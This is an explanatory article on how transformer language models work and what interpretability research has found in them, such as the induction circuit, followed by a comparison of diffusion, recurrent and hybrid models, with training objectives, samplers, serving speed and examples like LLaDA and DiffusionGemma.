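# Diffusion, recurrent and hybrid language models in use, and what they mean for interpretability research

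## How does a standard language model work, and what do interpretability researchers look for inside it?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Interpretability researchers try to explain how such a network arrives at its outputs by working out what the numbers inside it represent and which of its parts carry out each step of a computation. ChatGPT, Claude and most other familiar assistants run on transformers, a kind of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this dominance as the reason interpretability research mainly studies transformers.

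Standard language models write text from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start from masked or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions over several passes. Recurrent and hybrid models replace some or all of the transformer's attention layers with layers that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. If these newer models spread, much of what researchers have learned about the standard design could stop applying to the systems people use, or it could carry over if training on the same kind of text leads different networks to similar solutions. Judging which is more likely requires some knowledge of how the standard design works and what researchers have found in it.

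### Predicting the next token

Before a model sees any text, a small program cuts the text into tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The network takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. An autoregressive model treats the probability of a whole text x as the product of these one-step predictions:

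p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is all the tokens before it. For the text "the cat sat", the product is p(the) × p(cat | the) × p(sat | the cat). This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences, with the tokens taken in any order. Designers choose left-to-right order when they build a network to output these conditional probabilities. To generate text, software samples one token from the network's prediction, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

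During training, developers run the network over a large amount of existing text and adjust its weights to raise the probability of each token that came next. They measure the model's error with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over tokens. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 nats on that token.

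### Inside one transformer layer

A transformer first assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer changes only by adding another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a later layer can read whatever an earlier layer wrote, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by writing its negative.

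Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual vector h at every position by three learned matrices to get a query q = W_Q h, a key k = W_K h and a value v = W_V h. Roughly, the query encodes what sort of earlier position would be relevant, the key is what a query has to match, and the value is the content the head carries across if they match. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key of every position up to and including t, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Scores of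 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at t.

Positions after t get no weight. This restriction, called the causal mask, keeps the network consistent with the factorisation because it prevents any prediction from using the token being predicted.

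Elhage and colleagues pointed out that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes. W_Q and W_K determine the first, and W_V and W_O determine the second. A researcher can therefore study the two halves of a head independently, which matters for the induction circuit below.

The feed-forward part multiplies the vector h at one position by a matrix W_1 to get a wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies by W_2 to return to the original width: W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2. It uses the same weights at every position and moves no information between positions. Barez and colleagues say that attention mostly routes and combines information, while the feed-forward parts often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

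After the last layer, the residual vector is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward parts. (This description omits the rescaling that layers apply to their inputs.) A final matrix converts this vector into a score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

### The KV cache

The network runs again for each new token, but it can reuse most of its earlier computation. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software that runs the model stores them in a KV cache. For each new token, it computes only one new query, key and value per head, though it must still compare the new query with every stored key.

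The cache grows by the same amount with every token. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, list the dimensions of Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023: 32 layers with 1,024 heads in all, each 128 numbers wide. The cache stores one key and one value per head, so each token adds 2 × 1,024 × 128 = 262,144 numbers, or about half a megabyte at two bytes per number. Llama 2's full context of 4,096 tokens takes about 2.1 gigabytes. A model of the same shape would need about 52 gigabytes for a single 100,000-token conversation, compared with 14 gigabytes for its seven billion weights at the same precision.

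Newer transformers use less memory per token. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values. Memory use still grows in proportion to the length of the text, because softmax attention keeps a separate record of each past token and compares the current token with all of them.

### The researchers' tools

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text, whereas its weights stay fixed after training. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have moved from reading activations one neuron at a time to studying features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to some recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or naming a city. This approach assumes that a property corresponds to a straight direction. Barez and colleagues collect evidence for this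 assumption and counterexamples to it, and treat it as an approximation that works in some settings.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the model's activations. A researcher records activations on texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and trains the probe on them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the label, but this alone does not show that the model uses it.

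A probe also needs labels, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a small second network that turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary D. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is strongest and give it a name. The naming is the weak point: a feature can have a perfectly sensible description and play no part in the computation, and Barez and colleagues warn that this may be true of many.

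Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's activations, not just read them. They add a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs and check whether the output shifts as expected. With one such direction, they can make chat models more or less likely to refuse a request. Other parts of the network may still represent refusal in ways that nobody has located.

The logit lens takes the matrix that normally converts the final residual vector into vocabulary scores and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. Repeating this at each layer gives a provisional next-token prediction at each depth. The method works, to the extent that it does, because all layers add their outputs to the same running sum.

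Activation patching gives more direct evidence about causes. The researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run, and measures how the output changes. Yin and Steinhardt used it to find function-vector heads, which are attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Their prompts contain ten solved examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and then a new input. They shuffled the answers among the ten examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and ran the model on it. Then they replaced one head's output with that head's average output on intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. In ablation, a blunter method, the researcher removes a component, or fixes it at its average output, and measures how much worse the model performs.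 When interventions like these show that a set of components carries out a particular computation, researchers call the set a circuit.

### The induction circuit

The most famous circuit in language models was also one of the first discovered. Elhage and colleagues found it in toy transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

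In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, the right guess for the next token is C, since C followed B last time. The circuit predicts this using two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, puts nearly all its weight at every position on the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream.

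| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "A came just before" |
| 3 | C | "B came just before" |
| 4 | A | "C came just before" |
| 5 | B | "A came just before" |

The second head, the induction head, is in a later layer. At position 5, it forms a query from the current token, B. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches position 3, where the stream records that the previous token was B. The head's value carries position 3's own token, C. The head adds this information to the stream at position 5, which raises the logit of C.

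This task needs two layers. A single head scores position 3 against position 5 using only the tokens there, a C and a B, and neither token indicates that the C followed a B. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer small enough that the whole mechanism is visible in its weights. It has two layers of one head each and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. The second layer matches the current token against what the first layer retrieved, and the output layer emits the result.

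The heads implement a rule, not a table of common phrases, so they work even on gibberish, which gives researchers a clean test. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, feed a model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again, and score each head by how much attention weight it puts on the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.

Transformers can implement the induction circuit in more than one way. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw signs of a second version in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this version, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This requires positional information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has and the researchers' own models lacked. A fairly minor design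 decision can therefore change the mechanism while the behaviour stays the same.

### Induction and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads, which copy repeated strings, also account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's use of examples or facts in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the 450 extra tokens of context improve the model's predictions.

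They followed the training of 34 transformers, which had between 1 and 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the measure rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 at some point between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window. The one-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed neither change.

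Two things happening together is weak evidence of cause, and the group went on to intervene. They altered the attention heads so that each key became a learned blend of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. This change makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier than they did without it. The group also removed heads one at a time from trained small models. In those without feed-forward layers, nearly all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

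The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models and had only 14 or 15 training snapshots of each. They did have examples of induction heads that match by resemblance. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copies random strings also tracks corresponding words across English, French and German. Another works on lists of two-word lines. Given "January bird", it attends mainly to an earlier "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but not the pattern. The group rated its evidence as causal for small models and correlational for large ones.

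Later work has narrowed the claim. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve transformers of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, measuring in-context learning as accuracy on tasks with ten solved examples in the prompt. Because the two kinds of head overlap a little, they ablated induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. Models above a billion parameters then lost no more accuracy than when random heads were ablated. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy severely, and the gap widened with model size. On the older measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, ablating induction heads did more harm in all but the smaller models. The 2022 result therefore holds for the measure it used, but does not extend to learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start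 training as induction heads, while none changed in the opposite direction, so the simple circuit may be a stage on the way to the more abstract one.

Other researchers have found more attention heads related to the induction head. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns over abstract variables. They are distinct from ordinary induction heads, though their outputs resemble function vectors. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies heads that copy whole concepts spread over several tokens.

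All of these networks, from the two-layer toy models to Llama 2, are autoregressive transformers. Barez and colleagues say researchers have developed and tested interpretability methods overwhelmingly on this design. Ready-made SAEs, for example, exist for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, which also use it. An explanation can depend closely on the design it came from. The induction circuit, for instance, needs a separate key for each earlier position, which a recurrent layer doesn't keep. The circuit also predicts the next token, whereas a diffusion model may have to fill a gap with text on both sides. Further work on transformers could not show whether a network without these parts would learn the same rule, so researchers have since looked for induction in diffusion models and in Mamba, a recurrent design.

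## Is a diffusion language model something other than a transformer?

Diffusion language models are usually transformers. LLaDA, Mercury and DiffusionGemma, three prominent examples, have the same attention heads, feed-forward layers and residual stream as a standard transformer language model, but generate tokens in a different order. Mamba generates tokens one at a time from left to right, as the standard model does, but uses recurrent layers instead of attention.

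The designer of a language model chooses the order in which text is written separately from the kind of layer that moves information between positions. The order depends on the training objective and on the sampler, the program that turns the network's predictions into text. Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025) write in *Mercury* that the diffusion models their start-up, Inception Labs, sells are transformers. They call this choice "orthogonal" to the use of diffusion and say a diffusion model could have a recurrent network inside instead. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that diffusion specifies how to train a network and sample from it, not its architecture. Kuleshov is an author of both papers, so they are hardly independent sources, but the models also support the claim.

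Both autoregressive and diffusion language models can be built with either transformer or recurrent layers. Llama 2 is an autoregressive transformer. The recurrent Mamba and RWKV families are also autoregressive but don't use attention. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that uses a "vanilla Transformer". DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, is another diffusion transformer. Published examples of diffusion models with recurrent layers are few and recent. *DiffuMamba* (Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2025) used Mamba layers, and *Triplet-Block Diffusion RWKV* (2026) used RWKV.

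| | Softmax attention in every layer | Recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes one token at a time, left to right** | Llama 2, Gemma 4 | Mamba, RWKV |
| **Fills in or revises many positions over several passes** | LLaDA, Mercury, DiffusionGemma | DiffuMamba, *Triplet-Block Diffusion RWKV* |

Singh and colleagues replaced every attention layer in a diffusion transformer with a pair of Mamba-2 layers, one running forwards through the text and one backwards, because filling a gap requires the text on both sides of it. They kept the same writing order, data, masking procedure and training objective. The recurrent version had an average perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 55.1 on seven test sets, against 55.4 for the transformer, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The comparison is not quite even, because the recurrent version had about 1.3 times as many parameters.

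Google DeepMind's team did the reverse with DiffusionGemma. They fine-tuned the weights of Gemma 4, an autoregressive transformer, to fill in 256 tokens at a time. The fine-tuning used less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the new weights can still be loaded into the original Gemma 4 architecture, and the model then writes from left to right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, DiffusionGemma scored 73.2 when it wrote by diffusion and 79.8 when it wrote left to right, while Gemma 4 scored 82.3. The same weights can therefore belong in either row of the table, depending on the program that runs them.

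The two choices do interact in the attention mask. An autoregressive transformer uses a causal mask during training to hide the tokens it has to predict. Diffusion training hides them by masking or scrambling the input, so a diffusion transformer can do without the causal mask and usually does. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), both kinds of model use the same GPT-2-style transformer architecture, at sizes up to 2 billion parameters, and differ only in the attention mask and which tokens the network has to predict.

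A diffusion language model can even keep the causal mask, though. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, object that comparisons of diffusion and autoregressive models usually change both the mask and the writing order, so it is hard to tell which caused a difference. They trained a model on the masked-diffusion objective with a causal mask. They shuffled the tokens, gave the network the original position of the token it had to predict next, and let the mask hide everything later in the shuffled order.

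### The confusion in print

The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* would lead most readers to think Mercury 2 is an alternative to the transformer. The article correctly describes a model that refines several blocks of text at once. But it covers Inception's funding and Google's diffusion experiments under the heading "The AI industry is looking for what comes after the Transformer", and ends by saying that a growing number of start-ups are exploring alternatives to the transformer architecture and that it is unclear whether diffusion models will last.

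Khanna and colleagues had already written that Mercury models are transformers, a design they chose because efficient software for it exists and good training settings are easier to find. Their paper covers the earlier Mercury Coder models, so Inception could have changed the design for Mercury 2, but nothing in The Decoder's story suggests that it did.

Specialists mix the terms too. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, calls diffusion language models "a competitive architecture", although its main example, LLaDA, is a transformer. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* attributes the slowness of autoregressive models to "standard Transformer models", but Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* says that DiffusionGemma has the same architecture as Gemma 4. The model's technical report refers to the "architectural paradigm" of text diffusion. NVIDIA's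 catalogue page *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) has the plainest label, listing the architecture type as "Transformer".

### Masked diffusion as autoregression in any order

The models in the table are also more alike than they look. Because the chain rule holds for tokens in any order, the probability of "the cat sat" can also be written as p(sat) × p(the | sat) × p(cat | the, sat), as long as each prediction takes account of the known words' positions. Three tokens can be ordered in six ways, and an any-order autoregressive model learns to predict under all of them. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves that the any-order model's training objective is equivalent to that of masked diffusion, the kind of diffusion that replaces tokens with a mask symbol.

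The argument is short. For a text of n tokens, let σ be an order drawn at random from all n! possibilities. The any-order loss is

L = E_σ [ −Σ_k log p(x_σ(k) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(k−1)) ]

In masked diffusion, the training procedure draws a masking rate t uniformly between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and scores the network on the hidden tokens with a weight of 1/t:

L = E_t [ (1/t) Σ_(i hidden) −log p(x_i | visible tokens) ]

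The any-order model predicts tokens in a random order, so when m tokens are still missing, they are a random set, and each is equally likely to come next. The expected loss at this step is therefore the average loss over m randomly hidden tokens, and the full loss is the sum of these averages for m from 1 to n.

In masked diffusion, the probability of hiding exactly m tokens, weighted by 1/t and averaged over all masking rates, is 1/m. Multiplying the sum over the m hidden tokens by 1/m gives the same average, so the two losses are equal. In the example, the network fills in "the ___ sat" as the last step in two of the six orders, and it makes the same prediction in masked diffusion whenever only the middle word is hidden.

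*DUEL* (2026) traces any-order models back to NADE, a 2014 design that long predates the use of diffusion for text. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) shows that a later variation, which gives each position its own masking schedule, makes some orders more likely than others and lets the model learn the order during training.

The equality doesn't make left-to-right training and diffusion training interchangeable, because masked diffusion trains a model to predict tokens in every order, not just left to right. When Xue and colleagues trained the same small transformer both ways, the any-order version learned much more slowly at first. They suggest that it is hard for one set of weights to fit so many orders, and that many of the orders are uninformative.

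The equality also doesn't cover the way people normally generate text with these models. A sampler that reveals one token per pass is doing autoregression in a random order, but it needs one pass per token and so loses the speed that makes diffusion attractive. Practical samplers reveal several tokens at once, and *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) explains that the network predicts each of these tokens independently of the values sampled for the others. This can produce mismatched words, as in Kuleshov and colleagues' example "she sell", a mixture of "she sells" and "they sell".

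The equivalence does not apply to DiffusionGemma. Its training replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks. The model can also change a token it has already written in the current block, whereas an autoregressive model writes each token only once, whatever order it follows.

### Borderline cases

Block diffusion mixes the two writing orders. The model writes blocks from left to right and uses diffusion inside each block, so the probability of a text is a product over blocks:

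p(x) = ∏ p(x^b | x^<b)

Here x^b is block b and x^<b is all the blocks before it. According to *Block Diffusion* (2025), the training objective equals the autoregressive likelihood in expectation when the block size is one. When a single block covers the whole text, the model is an ordinary diffusion model. Most current models use block sizes between these two. Kuleshov and colleagues list 16 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for the LLaDA family and 256 for DiffusionGemma. Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma* documentation describes the generation program as an outer autoregressive loop with an inner diffusion loop.

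The layers still use softmax attention. Only the mask changes, so that each token can attend to all tokens in its own block and earlier blocks, but not to those in later blocks. Finished blocks no longer change, so the software can store their keys and values. A KV cache therefore doesn't prove that a model is autoregressive. *Set Diffusion* (2026) points out that each block has to wait for the one before it, which limits parallel generation and the freedom to fill gaps anywhere in the text.

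Speculative decoding also produces several tokens per pass, but it leaves the model autoregressive. A small drafting model proposes a few tokens, typically eight, and the large model checks them all in one pass against its own left-to-right predictions. Multi-token prediction gives a model extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead, and developers can use these predictions as the draft. On one NVIDIA H100 chip, this method raised Gemma 4's speed from 204 to 303 tokens per second, compared with about 1,480 for DiffusionGemma. Training with the extra outputs may alter what the network represents, but it doesn't change the causal mask or the order of the text.

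*Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) is harder to place in the table because its column is fixed but its row depends on which of three modes it uses to generate text. Its developers began with a pretrained autoregressive model, trained it on a trillion more tokens of left-to-right text, and then trained it on 300 billion tokens with the autoregressive and diffusion objectives together. It can generate text autoregressively, by diffusion, or by "self-speculation", in which the model does its own drafting.

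BERT, a Google model from 2018, fits the left-hand column of the table but neither row. It is a transformer without a causal mask, trained to fill in hidden tokens, and its architecture is close to LLaDA's. But models of this type train with a fixed share of tokens hidden, usually 15 to 25 percent, so their training doesn't cover texts with nearly every token hidden, which is where a diffusion model starts writing. LLaDA's training draws the share at random between 0 and 1. Nie and colleagues argue that this difference makes LLaDA a proper generative model, because its loss then bounds the probability of whole texts.

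Hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrent layers, can be either diffusion or autoregressive models. The hybrid version of DiffuMamba, a diffusion model, has one attention layer in every five and reached a perplexity of 51.2, better than the purely recurrent model or the transformer. *dQwen3.5* (2026) also covers diffusion models with hybrid attention. Most earlier hybrids, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, are autoregressive. The word "hybrid" can also describe decoding. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* mentions "hybrid diffusion-AR decoding", which means switching between writing orders and is unrelated to recurrent layers.

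### What the confusion costs

Counting diffusion models and recurrent models separately avoids two errors. A reader of The Decoder's story could list Mercury 2 alongside Mamba and overstate the move away from attention. A reader who went by NVIDIA's label would group DiffusionGemma with the other transformers and miss its departure from left-to-right writing. With separate counts, DiffusionGemma counts only as a diffusion model, while DiffuMamba counts as both diffusion and recurrent. Models that can write either left to right or by diffusion are still hard to count, because download figures don't show which mode people use.

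LLaDA, a diffusion language model, is a transformer without a causal mask. It has attention heads and a residual stream, and researchers can patch its heads as in Llama 2. If they treat it as a different kind of model, they may set aside what they know about these components. But they may also be wrong to assume that the induction circuit works as it does in a transformer with a causal mask, because LLaDA can copy from later text. In the sequence A B _ A B C, for example, it can fill the gap by copying the C at the end, which a causal mask would have hidden.

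## How do diffusion language models write text, and who uses them?

A diffusion language model learns to write by repairing corrupted text. During training, a program corrupts a passage by a random amount and the model predicts the original tokens. To write new text, the model repairs a passage that is entirely noise. Kuleshov and colleagues say most open models use masks as the noise.

### Training on masked text

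Suppose each word in "The keys are on the table" is one token. At a masking rate t of 0.5, the network might receive "The ___ are ___ the ___". It uses the words on both sides of each gap to assign a probability to every vocabulary entry at each masked position. If it gives 0.6 to "keys", 0.9 to "on" and 0.3 to "table", the negative logarithms are 0.51, 0.11 and 1.20, which add up to 1.82. Dividing by t gives a loss of 3.64 nats for the sentence.

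Dividing the loss by the masking rate stops lightly masked passages from counting too little. At a rate of one half, the program hides three of the six tokens on average and doubles their loss. At a rate of one sixth, it hides one token on average and multiplies its loss by six. The average number of hidden tokens times the loss multiplier is six at every rate.

This loss also puts a limit on how improbable the model can find the sentence. It equals the any-order loss, which for six tokens is an average over 720 orders. A model that picks an order σ at random and follows it produces the text x with probability E_σ[p_σ(x)], the average over all orders. Computing that average for a long text is hopeless, but the average of the negative logarithms can never be smaller than the negative logarithm of the average:

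−log E_σ[p_σ(x)] ≤ E_σ[−log p_σ(x)] = L

If there were only two orders, and the model gave the text a probability of 0.5 in one and 0.125 in the other, the left side would be −log 0.3125, or 1.16 nats, and the loss would be 1.39. The two sides are equal only if the model gives the text the same probability in every order. Training that lowers L therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the text's probability. Researchers can also use L to compare diffusion and autoregressive models on the same scale, although it may overstate the diffusion model's error.

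Early diffusion models did badly in this comparison. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), which used a simplified version of the objective, reported the best perplexities of any diffusion language model at the time. Kuleshov and colleagues, some of whom worked on that paper, say such models closed much of the gap with autoregressive models at small scale.

### A sentence in three passes

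To write the same sentence, the model starts with six masks. In each pass, it predicts all the missing tokens at once, and the sampler keeps the two predictions with the highest probabilities. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the kept predictions are in bold.

| Position | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **The, 0.80** | The | The |
| 2 | keys, 0.60 | **keys, 0.70** | keys |
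| 3 | are, 0.50 | are, 0.55 | **are, 0.88** |
| 4 | on, 0.65 | **on, 0.85** | on |
| 5 | **the, 0.85** | the | the |
| 6 | table, 0.20 | table, 0.35 | **table, 0.40** |

After the first pass, the text is "The ___ ___ ___ the ___". The second pass turns it into "The keys ___ on the ___", and the third completes it. An autoregressive model would need six passes.

The sampler leaves uncertain positions for later passes because it chooses the tokens within a pass independently. Suppose that in the first pass the network gives "keys" a probability of 0.6 and "key" 0.4, and gives a plural verb 0.6 and a singular verb 0.4. If the sampler drew both words in that pass, the noun and verb would disagree 48 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Once "keys" is in place, the network can predict a plural verb with almost complete certainty.

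Kuleshov and colleagues say every open diffusion model uses some rule of this kind. Some samplers keep the predictions with the lowest entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the vocabulary. A sampler may also keep every prediction that meets a threshold, rather than a fixed number of predictions, so easy text takes fewer passes.

### Changing a word already written

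The sampler in the example accepted "table" at a probability of only 0.40 because no other position was left to fill. Plain masked diffusion can't change the word afterwards. Every visible token in its training texts is correct, so the network gets no training in replacing a wrong one.

The usual remedy is remasking, but researchers use the word for two operations. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes LLaDA as filling every gap in each pass and then masking its low-confidence predictions again. This is the procedure in the table, where the first pass predicts "are" but doesn't keep it. In the stronger kind, the sampler masks a token it kept in an earlier pass. If it had written "The key are on the table", it could mask "key" and predict that position again using "are" as context.

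The stronger kind can improve the text a great deal if the user is willing to wait. Kuleshov and colleagues measured the improvement with MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles human writing. The score rose from 0.40 with 1,024 passes to 0.66 with 4,096, compared with 0.04 for plain masked diffusion and 0.76 for an autoregressive model. But running thousands of passes would give up the speed that attracts most users to diffusion.

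DiffusionGemma can revise its own tokens because it is trained on text corrupted with random tokens instead of masks. Unlike masks, random tokens do not mark where the text was corrupted, so the network has to assess every token. Kuleshov and colleagues say that masked models usually train faster and reach better perplexities, while models trained on random tokens tolerate faster sampling.

### Writing in blocks

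The original LLaDA has to process the whole text again on every pass. Any token may attend to any other, so a change in one place can alter the keys and values everywhere, and a KV cache would go out of date. The method also needs a fixed length before it starts. Block diffusion deals with both problems by finishing one stretch of text before it begins the next. The loss in *Block Diffusion* is the masked loss from above, added up over blocks, with each prediction also conditioned on the finished blocks x^<b. With masking rate t, it is

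L = Σ_b E_t [ (1/t) Σ_(i hidden in b) −log p(x_i | visible tokens in b, x^<b) ]

DiffusionGemma divides text into blocks in the same way and uses random tokens as noise. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model first processes the prompt with a causal mask and caches the resulting keys and values. It then fills a block with 256 random tokens. On each pass, every position in the block attends to the whole block and the cache, and the model predicts all 256 tokens.

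The sampler ranks these predictions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts them in that order until their combined entropy exceeds a budget of 0.1. It replaces all the other tokens with new random ones. A position accepted in one pass can fall outside the budget in the next and have its token replaced, which is how the model corrects mistakes.

Under a separate rule, the model stops once the average entropy is 0.005 or below and the most likely token at every position matches the previous pass. It may take up to 48 passes but averages about 12. It needs about 9 on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and 17 on competitive programming. The finished block then goes through the network once more with a causal mask, and its keys and values are added to the cache.

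Each pass receives the tokens from the previous pass, along with a vector at each position computed from the network's full set of predicted probabilities. Engineers call this self-conditioning. Probabilities split between two words can therefore influence later passes even when neither word appears in the text on the canvas.

### Why a busy server gains less

When an autoregressive model serves one user, the chip spends most of its time fetching the weights and the KV cache from memory. A single token needs little arithmetic, so most of the chip's computing units are idle. A diffusion model fetches the weights once per pass and uses the idle units to work on a whole block of tokens.

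Google DeepMind's team measured the effect with one request on an NVIDIA H100. A DiffusionGemma pass over 256 positions kept the chip busy for only 3.2 times as long as a Gemma 4 pass over one. With software overhead included, the diffusion pass took 13.56 milliseconds and yielded 19.74 tokens on average:

19.74 tokens ÷ 0.01356 seconds ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

That is 7.1 times Gemma 4's speed without multi-token prediction.

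Part of the extra time per pass comes from both models' mixture-of-experts design. Each feed-forward layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to 8 of them. A block of 256 tokens uses about 84 different experts, so the chip has to fetch many more weights than it would for one token.

The speedup depends on producing many tokens per pass. A model that produced only two, with each pass taking as long as DiffusionGemma's, would be slower than ordinary decoding. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) found the autoregressive model faster than both full and block diffusion in its tests, which used earlier models and software.

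A busy server can also use the idle computing units by grouping requests from many users into a batch, fetching the weights once and computing the next token for every user. The amount of arithmetic then matters more, and diffusion needs more of it. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions to produce about 20 tokens, or roughly 13 positions per token, whereas autoregressive decoding processes one.

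The studies disagree about where the advantage runs out:

- Google DeepMind's team found that Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction began to deliver more total tokens at about 32 simultaneous requests. The team had not tuned DiffusionGemma for large batches.
- *Optimus* (2026), which describes a serving system that adjusts the number of tokens it works on to the load, was 5.59 times as fast as autoregressive decoding with one request. With 256 requests, autoregressive decoding was 9.3 percent faster.
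- In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), block diffusion stopped gaining speed at a batch of about 8 with short prompts, while the autoregressive model kept improving up to 16. The diffusion model's peak was also much lower.

Better serving software is easing these limits. *FlowBlock* (2026), which works on several blocks at once, reached 1,471 tokens per second on the HumanEval coding test with a batch of 32, nearly three times the best result for LLaDA 2.1 with its usual software. An older system, D2F, slowed from 113 to 89 tokens per second as its batch grew from 1 to 32. These results compare only diffusion systems, so they don't show that diffusion would beat a well-run autoregressive server.

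It is also unclear how often servers are busy enough for this to matter. *Optimus* describes batches of 256 as uncommon in online serving, while Google's launch announcement for DiffusionGemma describes cloud servers that batch thousands of requests. Google says diffusion can cost more to run under heavy load and recommends DiffusionGemma for local use or for a few simultaneous users. It also warns that the speedup may be smaller on Apple's Mac chips, which have less computing power relative to their memory bandwidth.

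### Research models and conversions

LLaDA, released in February 2025, showed that masked diffusion could work at the size of a small general-purpose language model. Nie and colleagues trained its 8-billion-parameter version from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, in a single run and without tuning the training settings. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, describes LLaDA as comparable in accuracy to Meta's Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks. LLaDA also did better than GPT-4 at completing a poem in reverse order, a task that suits a model trained to predict in both directions.

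*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the series up to 100 billion parameters in December 2025, in work led by the Chinese company Ant Group. In June 2026, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) returned to 8 billion parameters with iLLaDA, a model trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Its base version scored 21.6 points higher than LLaDA on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and its chat version scored 16.5 points higher on HumanEval. The group published the weights.

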